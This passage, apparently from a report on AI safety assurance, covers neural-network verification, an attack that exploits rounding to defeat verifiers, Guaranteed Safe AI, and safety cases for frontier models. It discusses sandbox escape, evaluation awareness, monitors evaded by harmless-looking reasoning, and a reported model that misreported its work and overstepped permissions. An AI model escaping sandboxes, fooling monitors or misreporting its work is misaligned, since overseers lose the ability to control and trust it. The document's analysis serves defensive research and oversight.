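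*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear safety platform that compiles its control software with CompCert and strictly avoids the CompCert extensions that nobody has proved correct. This is sensible because it keeps the system within the conditions that the proof covers.

### Degrees of assurance

Kang and Kim call a statement assured when a formal proof of it is available. A proof is either available or not, so on their definition assurance has no degrees, and passing a million tests gives a sandbox no more assurance of safety than passing one.

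Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives when it finds no bugs, and when it is safe to stop. *STADS* (2018) offers one answer by comparing testing to collecting species. Each input takes some path through the program's code, and a path that no earlier input took counts as a new species. The probability that the next input reveals a new path indicates how much of the program's behaviour remains untested.

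A standard estimate of such a probability, which goes back to Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of samples. If 20 paths have each appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in a million. Many species seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen. In the *STADS* example, the estimated probability was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. At 1,000 inputs a second, we would expect to wait about 14 hours for the next new path.

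The estimate applies only to inputs that this fuzzer would generate. Suppose we press the buttons at random a million times in the version of the button program that stops at its maximum value. We would see two kinds of step, "add 4" and "subtract 6", each about half a million times. Because neither occurred exactly once, the estimated chance of seeing anything new would be zero, although the program has a fault. Random pressing lowers the number by 1 per press on average, so it would practically never get near the maximum. An attacker who had read the code would know to keep pressing A to reach it.

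*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises two other objections to borrowing statistics from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist can catch 100, mark and release them, and catch another 100. If 10 of those have marks, there are probably about 1,000 fish. But with software, it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and the samples are not independent. The first problem is smaller for *STADS* because a computer can tell paths apart automatically. The samples are still not independent, though, because many fuzzers create new inputs by altering earlier ones that worked well.

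Kang and Kim are right that none of these estimates proves a universal claim, because a chance of 2 in 100 million per input is not zero. But someone choosing between a sandbox tested for a day and one tested for a year needs to know how much better the second is, and a definition that doesn't allow for degrees can't be used to measure that difference.

Their own account also needs degrees of support once there is a proof. They write that a proof replaces one unproved statement with another, which is better because many proofs share it and people have studied it for longer. That compares how well the evidence supports the two statements. Evidence that the checker is sound, or that the model matches the machine, comes from testing, review and use. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model of a sandbox leaves out a path to the outside, and that agents would find any such path,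 even a perfect proof about the model leaves a 5% risk of escape. Tests of the real sandbox could reduce that figure, by an amount that depends on how likely they were to find the path.

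## Neural networks: which properties have been proved

We could prove the button program safe by reading its two short rules. Nobody writes such rules for a neural network, because training sets its thousands or billions of numerical parameters. But once training ends, the network is a fixed mathematical function, so we can try to prove statements about it.

Such a property specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For example, the region might contain every version of a cat photograph in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount, and the condition might be that the network still labels each version a cat. A program called a *verifier* looks for an input in the region that breaks the condition. It may find one, prove that there is none, or run out of time.

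### A network with two units

Many networks consist largely of *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Take a network with one input x and two such units:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x)

We want to prove that y stays below 0.1 for every x between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each unit in turn. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output also lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim. For y to reach 1, the first unit would have to output 1, which happens only at x = 1, and the second would have to output 0, which happens only at x = 0. Interval bounds ignore that both units receive the same x.

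We can do better by splitting the region at 0.5, where the first unit switches on:

- For x up to 0.5, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.
- For x from 0.5 upwards, the first unit outputs 2x − 1, so y = x − 1, which also lies between −0.5 and 0.

The exact range of y is therefore −0.5 to 0, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. Testing a million values of x would also have found no y above 0, but it would have left the values between them unchecked.

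Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 units could require 2^300 cases. Verifiers avoid most splits by first finding units that cannot switch within the region. The second unit in our example cannot switch because x is never negative.

Verifiers can also bound a unit by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Call the first unit's input z, so z = 2x − 1. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, which equals x, so y is at most x − x = 0. ReLU(z) is also at least z/2, so y is at least (2x − 1)/2 − x = −0.5. These bounds give the exact range of y without splitting. Any slope from 0 to 1 would give a valid lower bound on ReLU(z), but slopes of 0 and 1 would each give a lower limit on y of only −1. The best current verifiers search for good slopes, pass the lines through the network layer by layer,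 and split only when the result is still too loose. Once the bounds settle one part of the region, the verifier doesn't need to split that part further, much as the checkers proof could skip most positions.

### Advice for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. An early version used a table of more than two gigabytes, which might have been too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

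Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered this insufficient to show that the networks never gave wrong advice, because the inputs vary continuously. They built a verifier of the same name, which lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for a counterexample. It then repairs these units one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

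The table gives some of their results.

| Property, in simplified form | Result |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks |
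| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested |

The first row took about four and a half days of computing. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The property was stricter than the engineers needed. The failure in the last row was a real fault, and it confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had already appeared in simulations. The team planned to retrain the network.

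Three verifiers can now settle all 186 combinations of network and property from this work, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They prove the property in 139 cases and find counterexamples in the other 47. These proofs cover only the advice the networks give. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of the flight paths.

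### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually model networks using exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how an attacker can use this. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier designed to settle every case. Their attack has three steps:

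1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that small changes to it will not alter the label.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that comes closest to altering the label.
3. Make random changes of less than one part in a million to that image until rounding tips the real network into the wrong answer.

The result is an image that the network mislabels, although the verifier had wrongly certified that no such image existed. Jia and Rinard found such images for five ways of running the same networks in PyTorch, a common software library. The five ways round numbers differently, so the attack has to search for a separate image for each.

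An ordinary photograph would rarely fall so close to the boundary between two labels, so this weakness matters mainly when someone is looking for a failure. An attacker who can also design the network has an easier task, and Jia and Rinard designed one that misled a second verifier, CROWN. A company that used a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside firm would be exposed to this attack. Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting tolerances can't fix the problem. Either the verifier must allow for every rounding error in its own calculations and the network's, or the network should use whole numbers.

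### What the competitions show

Developers of verifiers have competed every year since 2020 on shared sets of problems and comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, one withdrew, and the organisers used 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 verifiers and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, which uses lines with adjustable slopes and splits the problem where necessary, won in both years.

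Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the verifier solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on seven of the track's 24 problem sets.

| Type of network | Parameters | Property | Proved | False | Unsolved |
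|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording leaves the label unchanged | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000–680,000 | Plans nearly satisfy the physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
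| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | Same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of its units fixed. The transformers in the table have only tens of thousands of parameters, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLU, such as multiplying one computed value by another.

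The share of problems solved also depends on how people chose the problems. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 networks, the designers removed images that a simple method could already verify. The 94% is therefore useful for comparing verifiers, but it does not estimate the chance of success on a new network.

One set of problems came from networks trained to be easy to verify. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes labelled 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a single proof can cover about 10^2147 images. When the limit was 8 steps, a similar network labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct for 35.5%.

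These proofs cover images close to particular test images. They do not apply to a new photograph, although a verifier could check that one too. For photographs in general, the 66% figure is only an estimate from a sample.

### How far to trust a verifier

Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such verdict, and another verifier gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

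Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it, but a false proof is harder to expose unless another verifier finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, six verifiers solved at least one problem. Only ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the winner reported 123. No verifier found a counterexample, but this only weakly supports ACT's other 77 proofs, because the designers had removed the images for which a standard attack could find one. They warn that the set may not reveal faulty verifiers, and ten of ACT's verdicts on other problems were rejected.

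Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if it samples inputs and finds no violation. It therefore treats a clean record as a proof, though its developer acknowledges that such verdicts are not guaranteed. On ACAS Xu it reported that 115 properties held, and the organisers rejected none of these verdicts. On 21 problems about image-generating networks, they accepted 19 of its verdicts and rejected two.

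The organisers now use problems with known answers, including some with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Because of rounding, they also let a counterexample refute another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions with no tolerance for error when they run the network on a specified version of the software. They admit that the verdict in borderline cases may still depend on how that software rounds. They eventually want each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does for mathematical proofs.

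### Why language models are further away

The four language models in Kaneko's backdoor experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Better methods and faster computers may narrow this gap. Two other obstacles have little to do with computing power.

Sentences have no natural region of similar inputs. A small change to a photograph changes its numbers only slightly, but changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewording can preserve it. For the sentence classifiers in the table, researchers got around this by taking a sentence, such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot, and generating variants with the same meaning. Another model converted each variant into 30 numbers. The region was the smallest box that contained all the variants, and the classifier had to give every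 point in the box the same label.

The box may miss a rewording that nobody generated. It also contains points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not correspond to anything a user could type. The proof does not cover the model that converts sentences into numbers, which is much larger than the classifier. A chatbot conversation adds further difficulties because each answer becomes part of the next input and the program picks its words partly at random.

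The other obstacle is stating the condition that the output must meet. "The label does not change" is exact, but nobody has a formal specification of "harmless". Whether an explanation of a poison is harmful depends on who asks and what they do with it. We could train a second network to judge harm and then prove that the first never produces an answer the judge rejects. The image-generating networks in the competition are verified in a somewhat similar way. Each must draw a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance in the picture. A proof shows that the estimate is close to the requested distance, but the vehicle could still be at the wrong distance if the second network is mistaken. For a chatbot, an attacker would look for harmful answers that the judge accepts.

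### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out how a network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used such an understanding to shorten proofs about the performance of very small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list.

If each list has four numbers and each number has 64 possible values, there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them would prove exactly how often it is right, but the number of lists grows 64-fold with each extra position. If we know that the network works by giving more weight to larger numbers, we can check, for each pair of values, whether the larger one gets enough extra weight to decide the answer whatever else is in the list. There are only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.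 If some pairs fail the check, we count the lists that contain them as possible errors, and the proof gives a lower limit on the network's accuracy instead of the exact figure.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network better leads to shorter proofs. The method also tests the explanation of the network. A program combines the explanation with the network's parameters and calculates the worst accuracy consistent with both, so a wrong explanation usually gives a poor limit on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess explanations obtained by any other method, and lists later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

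The main difficulty is that a proof must assume the worst about the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. If ten unexplained parts can each shift a score by up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1, even though independent shifts in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.3. In a large network, these allowances can add up until the proven limit is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. That would probably extend the method to larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof about every case.

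Picking the largest number also has an exact definition of success. A complete explanation of a chatbot would help us predict what it does, but we would still need to specify what it must not do.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed an approach for AI systems that could cause serious harm. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
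- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

One set of problems in the 2026 competition contains small versions of all three. A network steers a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. The world model is another small network, trained to imitate the drone's motion. The specification requires a certain quantity to keep falling as the drone returns to steady flight, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. This condition is similar to an invariant in that checking one step at a time establishes where the drone will end up. The verifier proved 68 of the 80 problems and found counterexamples to the other 12. The whole network had only 275 parameters and six inputs.

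The most serious objection, which the drone also illustrates, is that the proof depends on the world model. If the real drone flies differently from the model, the proof does not apply. Kang and Kim saw the same problem in the July sandbox breach. Engineers have reliable physical equations for a drone, but no comparable equations exist for how millions of people will respond to a chatbot's advice.

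A world model does not have to be exact. It can allow for a range of behaviour, such as any wind up to a certain speed, and the proof then holds as long as reality stays within that range. The interval bounds in our small example worked this way, since −1 to 1 was correct though wider than necessary. But a range wide enough to include everything people might do would probably contain some harmful outcome for almost any system, so the verifier could not prove the system safe.

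The same defender could respond to the lack of a specification for "harmless" by restricting what the AI system does. For example, engineers can specify the limits of a power grid, and the competition's verifiers can already prove that small planning networks nearly respect them. Verifying the network may also be unnecessary. If an AI system must supply a proof with every plan or program it produces, a small checker can reject any output without a valid proof, however large and poorly understood the system is. This seems the most promising form of the proposal, because the computation needed for checking no longer depends on the size of the network. But it only works for tasks with an exact specification, so it would not cover a general-purpose assistant.

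Dalrymple and colleagues expect systems with such guarantees to remain competitive with systems without them. The photo classifiers suggest otherwise for networks trained to be verifiable, since stronger guarantees came with lower accuracy. But writing proofs and verifiers seems to be taking less work. Two researchers had Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition, with 3,108 problems solved and no rejected verdicts. AI systems also write many proofs in Lean. This progress helps mainly with the verifier, while world models and specifications still depend on people's knowledge of the setting and decisions about what is acceptable.

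Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that above certain levels of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. Developers of a small flight controller might be able to do this with a proof and tests of its world model. Developers of a large language model would have to rely mostly on other kinds of evidence.

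## Safety cases for frontier AI models

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It lets developers combine tests, records of use, expert judgement and proofs when none of them is enough alone. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the debate about using them for *frontier AI*, the most capable models of the day, is recent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

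### Claim, setting, argument and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, break a safety case down into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and it should name the setting in which it applies. Evidence consists of facts such as test results. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. A very small safety case for a reactor's emergency shutdown system might look like this:

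- Claim: the system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands.
- Setting: this reactor, this version of the software, and the incidents in the plant's safety analysis.
- Evidence: 3,000 simulated demands without a failure.
- Argument: the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/3,000 with 95% confidence, as long as the simulated demands are independent and have the same mix as real ones.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which part is wrong. They might doubt the simulator, for example, or point out that the plant has since changed its software.

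Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers developed this approach for systems they build to exact specifications. They list the ways a system could fail, often by starting from an accident and working backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They then split the main claim into smaller claims about components and procedures. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) writes that nuclear regulators expect several layers of protection, continuous audits of the safety case's assumptions, and an explicit analysis of uncertainty. After approval, the case changes little until the design changes.

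Language models don't fit this pattern well, because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know when the supplier has changed it.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 publications on safety cases and related arguments, most of them about AI, and found three common weaknesses. Many claim that a system is "no worse than" another without establishing how safe the other system is. Many do not say how recent or independent their evidence is. At most a tenth connect their claims to monitoring after release.

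### Judging a new model by its predecessors

Lee and colleagues illustrate inductive reasoning with the example of an updated language model. People have used two earlier versions safely for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too. Lee and colleagues warn that confidence in such an argument depends on how well the tests cover real conditions.

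The inference needs at least five assumptions:

- Somebody would have noticed if the earlier versions had caused harm.
- The earlier versions were safe enough to serve as the standard.
- The benchmarks measure whatever kept the earlier versions safe.
- People will give the new version similar tasks, tools and permissions.
- The new version is no better than the earlier ones at recognising a test.

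Greater capability in a new version makes the assumptions about benchmarks, use and test recognition less secure, but it doesn't affect whether the assumptions about the earlier versions' record are true. People tend to give a better model longer tasks and more access, and a better model may recognise more tests.

The benchmarks can fail because a clean record does not show whether a model was unwilling to do something or unable to do it. Suppose the earlier versions notice a way around a restriction in one task in a million, and use one in 1,000 of the ways they notice. They break a restriction about once in a billion tasks, so a year with ten million tasks has about a 99% chance of being clean. Now suppose the new version also uses one in 1,000 of the ways it notices, but notices one in every 100 tasks. It will break a restriction about 100 times in the next ten million tasks. The benchmarks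 would reveal this only if they included restrictions that the new version could get around and the old ones could not.

The year of use also covers only two versions, however many answers it includes. If we count versions instead of answers, as with Waymo's software updates, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/4 that the next version is safe. Any further confidence has to come from the benchmarks and knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

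Newer versions are sometimes worse. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and on staying within its permissions. The newer model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. An argument from the predecessor's record alone would have cleared GPT-6.1 Astra, but the argument in Lee and colleagues' example would not have, because the model scored lower than its predecessor.

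A developer can limit the inference from past tests to small increases in capability. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) describes a rule under which a model needed no further testing if it was not "notably more capable" than its predecessor. The threshold was a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements. Claude Opus 4.1 was below the threshold, though Anthropic ran some tests voluntarily. Such a rule works only if the developer compares each model with the last one it tested fully. If five successive models each tripled effective compute, the total increase would be 243-fold, but no single step would reach the threshold.

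### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

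The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines. Developers should attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and avoid rewarding models that cheat. They should also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds for blocking. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

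The proposal would also have several senior managers review each safety case and let any one of them stop the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This rule addresses one cause of the July breach, when staff missed or failed to act on warnings.

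*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started using safety cases by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models constantly try to break out of the training environment. An outsider would need to know how many attempts the models made and what they found to judge how strong this evidence is.

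Anthropic's published risk reports come closer to a full safety case. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment risk on eight numbered claims. One of them, supported by four arguments, is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Pervasive here means not confined to particular contexts.

| Argument | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment on this basis |
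|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that these particular models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Results of the alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Several moderate arguments can justify a stronger conclusion, provided that they would not all fail for the same reason. If experience with earlier models leaves a 10% chance of severe misalignment, a clean result from an assessment that catches nine such models in ten reduces it to about 1%. But the earlier models' good record comes partly from similar assessments, so both arguments could fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that these assessments cannot detect this kind of misalignment at all. In that case the earlier record would be weak evidence, and we would put the chance of misalignment at 50%. Allowing for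 this possibility, the chance of misalignment after a clean result is about 3.8%, more than three times as high.

One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is evaluation awareness, which could cause this kind of problem. The report also warns that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, which would weaken the argument from earlier models in particular. If the company is wrong and pervasive misalignment has gone undetected, the report considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated", for example by monitoring.

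Anthropic's overall risk rating has risen during 2026. In February it called the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions "very low but not negligible". In July it assessed Claude Opus 5 by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had rated very low. It judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes the resulting rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Because this rating relied on the one for Fable 5, any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5. By 1 September Anthropic had raised the overall rating to "low", after disclosing incidents involving its models.

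Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and referred readers to the August report for its reasons. The argument therefore applies to Opus 5.5 only as far as the model resembles those covered in August. According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026), Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on almost every measure in an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic also says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

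It seems reasonable to keep the rating unchanged despite the best audit scores so far, because the audit is relevant to only some of the claims in the August argument. The scores also leave out some of what people mean by safety. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards the company uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

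### What outside evaluators could check

Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. In its summary of the system card, Anthropic cites external testing to support its finding that the model does not greatly speed up AI research. For the misalignment rating, it cites its own August report.

An outside estimate can give people something specific to argue about. In November Anthropic again rated misalignment risk as "low", this time for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed but disputed Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up this research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, and the early version of Mythos that METR tested was better at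 AI research than the released one. These differences matter because a safety case should cover the version that people will use.

To check for misalignment, evaluators could write their own scenarios, which the developer has never seen, and run them on the version due for release. They could read a random sample of real transcripts, including ones that the developer's monitor had classified as harmless. They could also train some models to misbehave and count how many the developer's tests catch. If the tests caught 18 out of 20, we could be 95% confident that they would catch more than about 72% of models that misbehave in similar ways.

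Independent checks seem to be rare in alignment research. Navaie examined ten papers in a pilot study, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external adversarial test of its main claim. He calculates an upper limit of 27.8% for the share of papers that cite one, close to the 30% that the rule of three would give. He classified the papers himself and is running a larger study with a second reader.

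### Evidence for one claim

To assess the claim "this model will not act outside its authorised scope in deployment", we first need to know what the scope is. For example, a company might use an agent to fix bugs in a program, allowing it to edit that program's files and run its tests, but not to contact anyone, publish anything or open other projects.

Benchmark scores work best for comparing models. Punto Informatico's *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda* reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its instructions 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's audit. The headline means "Claude Opus 5.5 will not attack any company", but a lower rate does not show that it never will. If Opus 5 oversteps in one task in 1,000, an 85% reduction still leaves 150 breaches in a million tasks, and a company that gives the new model seven times as much work will see about as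 many breaches as before. The rates in actual use may be quite different, because audit scenarios are not a random sample of real work.

Months of monitored use give a better estimate of the actual breach rate than testing does, because the tasks are real. Suppose the agent completes a million independent tasks and the monitor reports no breach. If the monitor catches half of all breaches, the upper limit on the rate is about 6 in a million. This limit applies only to the permissions the agent had during those months. If the company then gives the agent access to customer accounts, the record contains no tasks in which the agent could have misused that access.

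An adversarial search that finds no failures can be evidence about the model or about its surroundings. If testers cannot find a task that leads the agent to overstep, that is evidence about the agent's behavior. If strong models cannot break out of a sandbox, that is evidence about the sandbox, and it still counts if the agent tries to escape. The size of the search matters in both cases. Suppose a gap in the sandbox lets one escape attempt in 100,000 succeed. Testers who make 10,000 attempts have about a 90% chance of missing it. If one task in 100 leads the deployed agent to attempt an escape, ten million tasks will produce about 100,000 attempts and, on average, one escape.

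Evidence about internal states can help distinguish an agent that respects its limits from one that does so only when it recognises a test. It is less useful when the agent has misunderstood its instructions. An agent that wrongly believes it may open another project might show no sign of deception, because it isn't deceiving anyone. Monitoring the agent's written reasoning is also limited, because a monitor can flag only what the agent writes down. OpenAI measures how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It also recommends hiding the reasoning from the programs that score a model during training, because the model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

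A proof about the software around an AI agent does not depend on the agent's intentions. Engineers could prove that a gate between the agent and everything else passes only actions on a fixed list. If the gate is the only way out and no action on the list can send a message, the agent cannot contact anyone, however capable it is. But the limits a company sets on an agent's work usually involve judgements that the list does not capture. For example, if the list allows the agent to edit a program's files, the gate would let it delete a test that the program keeps failing, even though the company would not have approved that.

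The table shows what each kind of evidence can support and what the company should do after replacing the model with a new version.

| Evidence | Strongest conclusion it supports | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The model oversteps less often than another model in these scenarios | Run the tests again, with some new scenarios |
| Monitored use | Breaches are rarer than a stated rate, with these tasks and permissions | Start a new record, with limited access at first |
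| Failed adversarial search | A search of this kind and size is unlikely to find a breach | Repeat it with searchers at least as capable as the new model |
| Internal states | The model does not knowingly overstep in the cases examined | Find and test the internal patterns again |
| Proof about the software | Actions outside the list cannot pass the gate | Keep the proof, but look again for ways around the gate |

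No combination of these fully supports the original claim. A safety case could instead claim only that the software blocks every action outside the list and that the agent misuses the permitted actions in fewer than a stated number of tasks. Lee and colleagues describe claims of this kind, which hold only within stated limits. Some also require the system to stop or hand over to a person when it leaves those limits.

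### When the agent can cross the boundary

A serious objection is that safety engineering assumes that a system has a boundary and a known operating setting. An aircraft may meet unexpected weather, but an AI agent may look for gaps in its own safety case. It may also write new programs, use online services and exchange messages with other agents, and each of these can become part of the system that the safety case must cover. Lee and colleagues note that a model's behaviour depends so strongly on its prompts, tools and users that nobody can assess its safety separately from them. Navaie adds that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system.

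If this is right, a safety case for a capable agent could do harm, because managers might trust it as much as one for an aircraft even though the evidence is far weaker.

Navaie replies with a comparison to medicine. Clinical trials cannot cover every patient, but agreed standards of evidence still make claims about treatments more reliable and easier to challenge. Writing down assumptions gives reviewers something to check. If OpenAI had written down its mistaken assumption about a supporting service before the July breach, a reviewer could have asked whether anyone had tried to make the service do more than its intended job. Once the assumption turned out to be false, the company could also have identified every decision that relied on it.

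A safety case can be useful without proving that an agent is safe. Even a weak argument can show that the agent should have fewer permissions or that a release should wait. Developers can also make the setting more predictable by restricting it, for example by training without live internet access or by limiting a system to tasks with an exact specification. Limiting the tasks in this way is the most promising form of Guaranteed Safe AI.

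The reply is convincing only if the people who write the case would accept that it had failed. thezvi thinks that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds mostly turn out well but ultimately depend on impressions. Scores rise with each model, and the company then decides whether they are high enough to matter. He asks what higher score would have changed its decision on one biological weapons threshold. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an organisation approves a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. The limit constrains the organisation only if it set the limit before seeing the score.
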